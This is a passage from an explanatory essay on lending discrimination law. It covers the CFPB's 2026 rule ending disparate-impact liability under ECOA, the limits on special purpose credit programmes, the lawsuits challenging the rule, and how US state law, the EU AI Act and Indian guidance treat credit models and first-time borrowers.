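The CFPB argues, mainly from the law's wording, that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the Fair Housing Act does, relying heavily on a phrase that makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The phrase refers to the result of an action, whatever its motive. ECOA has no such phrase. It prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, which the bureau reads as covering only intentional discrimination. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional committee reports, and the bureau gives those much less weight than the law's text.

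Critics answer that Congress chose "on the basis of" deliberately. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule, the Supreme Court used that phrase in the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and the Senate report on ECOA cited the case as a guide. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. The bureau responds that the 1971 ruling used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the choice of phrase proves little.

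Critics also point to the Fair Housing Act's section on lending. Like ECOA, it has no wording about effects, but the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it, and critics see no reason to treat ECOA differently. The bureau replies that this section exempts property appraisers, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination, and that ECOA has no comparable exemption. That distinction is reasonable, but it relies on a few lines of a ruling about another law. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for ECOA. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, and two others have assumed without deciding that they are possible.

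The bureau also argues that fear of liability pushes lenders to adjust their policies by race or sex, which may itself be unconstitutional. It says this fear adds to the burden on companies that build and use AI models, which could keep those models from widening access to credit. The plaintiffs expect the opposite, because a model trained on past lending can repeat earlier discrimination in its predictions. Neither prediction is well tested for first-time borrowers.

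### Programmes for a particular group

ECOA allows some lending programmes that use a protected trait. Under a special purpose credit programme, a lender may reserve loans for a group with a particular need, such as minority business owners. Non-profits and lenders carrying out a programme authorised by law may run these programmes. For-profit lenders may also run them under standards that the CFPB sets.

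The 2026 rule tightens those standards in several ways:

| | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, national origin or sex as a condition | Allowed | Banned |
| Religion, marital status, age or public assistance as a condition | Allowed | Allowed only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused because of that trait |
| Whom the programme may serve | People who probably would not get the loan, or would get worse terms | People who would not get the loan |

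The bureau argues that a programme for one race or sex necessarily discriminates against everyone else and so needs a strong justification. Congress allowed such programmes for people who would otherwise be unable to get credit, but the bureau says it found no credit market today in which people could not get a loan because of their race or sex. Refusing someone a loan for either reason is already illegal.

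Commenters objected that, for the traits still allowed, a lender would have to declare that it would otherwise have broken the law by refusing the borrower. The bureau considers it appropriate to require that explanation. Few lenders will want to put it in writing, so the conditions come close to a ban. Lenders can still design programmes for first-time borrowers, however. The official commentary still gives "credit inexperience" as an example of why a lender might design a programme for people who fail its usual standards, and the bureau confirms that a programme open to everyone regardless of protected traits does not need the exemption. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit that campaigns for borrowers, is therefore too broad on first-time borrowers when it concludes that the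 rule makes for-profit programmes functionally unavailable.

### When a neutral rule becomes a proxy

A lender can therefore reserve test loans for people who have never borrowed, or lower its cut-off for them, without using race or sex. But the lender's reasons still matter, because under the new commentary a neutral criterion is illegal if it serves as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected trait.

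Suppose the hypothetical lender makes 60 test loans to first-time applicants to learn their default rate. That business purpose has no connection to race. If its internal plan instead described the same loans as a way to raise minority approvals, a rejected applicant with a credit file could argue that "first-time" was a stand-in for race. A lender that wants to reach first-time borrowers faces less legal risk if it defines and measures its goal as lending to first-time borrowers.

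The law is less clear on whether a lender may compare several equally accurate models and choose the one with the smallest racial gap, because that choice uses race even if none of the models does. Commenters asked the bureau to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions. The bureau declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Regulation B still lets lenders collect otherwise forbidden information for a formal self-test, but a lender that finds a gap this way may hesitate to act on it.

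The rule makes outreach easier. Regulation B prohibits statements that discourage people from applying because of a protected trait, and regulators had sometimes treated advertising to one group as discouraging others. The bureau has now rejected that interpretation, so a lender can advertise to recent immigrants or young women who don't apply because they expect to be refused. But the change also protects a lender that advertises only in wealthy neighbourhoods. The bureau acknowledges that this may make credit harder to get for some people, including elderly, minority and low-income customers who depend on local branches.

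### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance filed its case in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026, together with another non-profit, Rise Economy, and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders check their models for discrimination. The companies say they have lost work as lenders respond to the rule. They must show harm to sue, so they have an interest in saying this, but it is an early sign that some lenders tested their models because the law required it.

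The plaintiffs also challenge how the bureau made the rule. They say the comment period lasted only 32 days and ran over Thanksgiving, and that the bureau skipped a required review of the effects on small businesses and did not properly weigh costs and benefits. They add that Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, does not lawfully hold the post. The bureau replies that people had enough time to comment, since it received about 64,500 comments.

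According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal news site, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Both sides are asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. The site predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau.

A second case began in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community development groups. Lawyers from the Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center represent them. They challenge the same three changes: the end of disparate impact, the narrower ban on discouragement and the limits on special programmes. Lenders operate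 under the rule until a court sets it aside.

### Mortgages and state law

Two other bodies of law still apply to disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, and the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on the Act still stands. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot overturn the ruling.

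For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, which are the most likely first loans, borrowers have to rely on state law. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination law, though not all of these laws cover disparate impact. It considers the laws in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York strong. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there, and Maryland added a ban on policies with discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

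New Jersey went further in December 2025, when its civil rights agency adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact that covers lending and automated decision tools. Opponents have challenged the rule in court. A lender that wants one model for the whole country may still have to look for less harmful alternatives, because the strictest state it operates in can set the standard.

### The European Union

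The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Lawmakers amended the Act to delay the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, developers must train and test high-risk systems on relevant and sufficiently representative data, look for bias and identify gaps in the data. For the invented lender, the 360 first-time applicants with no known outcome are an obvious gap. Reject inference and test loans are two ways to address it, but the Act requires neither.

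EU data protection law normally bars companies from processing data on ethnic origin, religion or health. The AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. The company must restrict access to the data and delete it once the bias is corrected. The exception first applied to companies that develop high-risk systems, and the amended Act also covers companies that use them, such as a bank that buys a score from another firm. A European lender can therefore measure ethnic gaps directly, while an American one has to guess ethnicity from surnames. Sex, age and credit history are not restricted categories, so a lender can study first-time borrowers without the exception.

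A lender allowed to use ethnic origin to test a model still cannot use it to make credit decisions. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive bars lenders from using sensitive data or information from social networks in creditworthiness assessments. EU equality law also bans indirect discrimination by sex or ethnic origin, a concept similar to disparate impact. If a lender's neutral rule puts one of these groups at a particular disadvantage, the lender has to justify the rule, as American lenders had to before July.

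The directive makes it harder to lend in order to learn. A lender may grant consumer credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. An applicant with a 75% chance of repayment is below the invented lender's break-even point but could reasonably count as likely to repay, while an applicant with a 30% chance could not. A lottery among applicants just below the cut-off is therefore much easier to defend in Europe than one that includes every rejected applicant.

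### India

In its January 2025 directions on credit information, India's central bank advises lenders, as a best practice, not to reject a first-time borrower's application just because the person has no credit history. The finance ministry repeated this in Parliament that August and added that the central bank sets no minimum credit score. Lenders still decide according to their own commercial policies.

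The advice rules out a blanket refusal but leaves much of the decision to the model. Suppose a lender scores all its first-time applicants at 79%, because it knows little about them, and its cut-off is 80%. It would reject them all without an explicit rule about credit history. To enforce the advice, a regulator would have to compare approval rates for first-time applicants with those for other people of similar income, and ask the lender what other information it had considered.

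India also goes further than the United States or the EU in directing credit to groups. Domestic commercial banks must direct 40% of their lending to priority sectors and 12% to "weaker sections", which include Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and some women. These targets apply to a bank's whole portfolio, so, as with demographic parity, a bank can meet them by lending more to members of these groups who already have a credit record.

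### What each system allows

| Objective | United States | European Union | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict repayment accurately | Permitted, without protected traits other than age | Permitted, without sensitive or social network data | Permitted, but a missing credit history should not be the only reason for refusal |
| Estimate missing outcomes | Permitted | Permitted, and helps with the duty to find data gaps | Permitted |
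| Limit gaps between races or sexes | Separate cut-offs forbidden; choosing the model with the smallest gap unclear | Testing for gaps permitted; separate cut-offs by ethnic origin forbidden, by sex doubtful | Portfolio targets required; separate cut-offs unclear |
| Limit gaps between first-time and other borrowers | Permitted, unless a proxy for a protected trait | Permitted, if it does not cause unjustified indirect discrimination | Permitted, and in line with official advice |
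| Lend in order to learn | Permitted, with limits on mortgages and cards | Permitted for people likely to repay; otherwise forbidden for consumer credit | Permitted, with limits on microfinance |
| Count the borrower's benefit | Permitted, without protected traits | Permitted, without sensitive data | Permitted |

In the United States, separate rules limit what lenders can learn from test loans by requiring mortgage lenders and card issuers to consider whether a borrower can afford the payments. In India, repayments on a microfinance borrower's loans may not exceed half of the household's monthly income. Such limits restrict test loans but also protect the people who take them.

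American lenders must also send refused applicants a notice giving the main reasons. A lender that runs a lottery would find this notice awkward to write, because it would have to explain that the applicant's score fell in a range where it approves only some people.

A fairness objective that counts the benefit to borrowers raises fewer legal problems than one that limits gaps between groups, but it can still raise some. If trials showed that loans helped women more than men, an American lender could not give women extra points, because ECOA bars sex discrimination in every aspect of a credit transaction. The lender could use facts such as the purpose of the loan or the state of the business, provided it did not choose them as stand-ins for sex.
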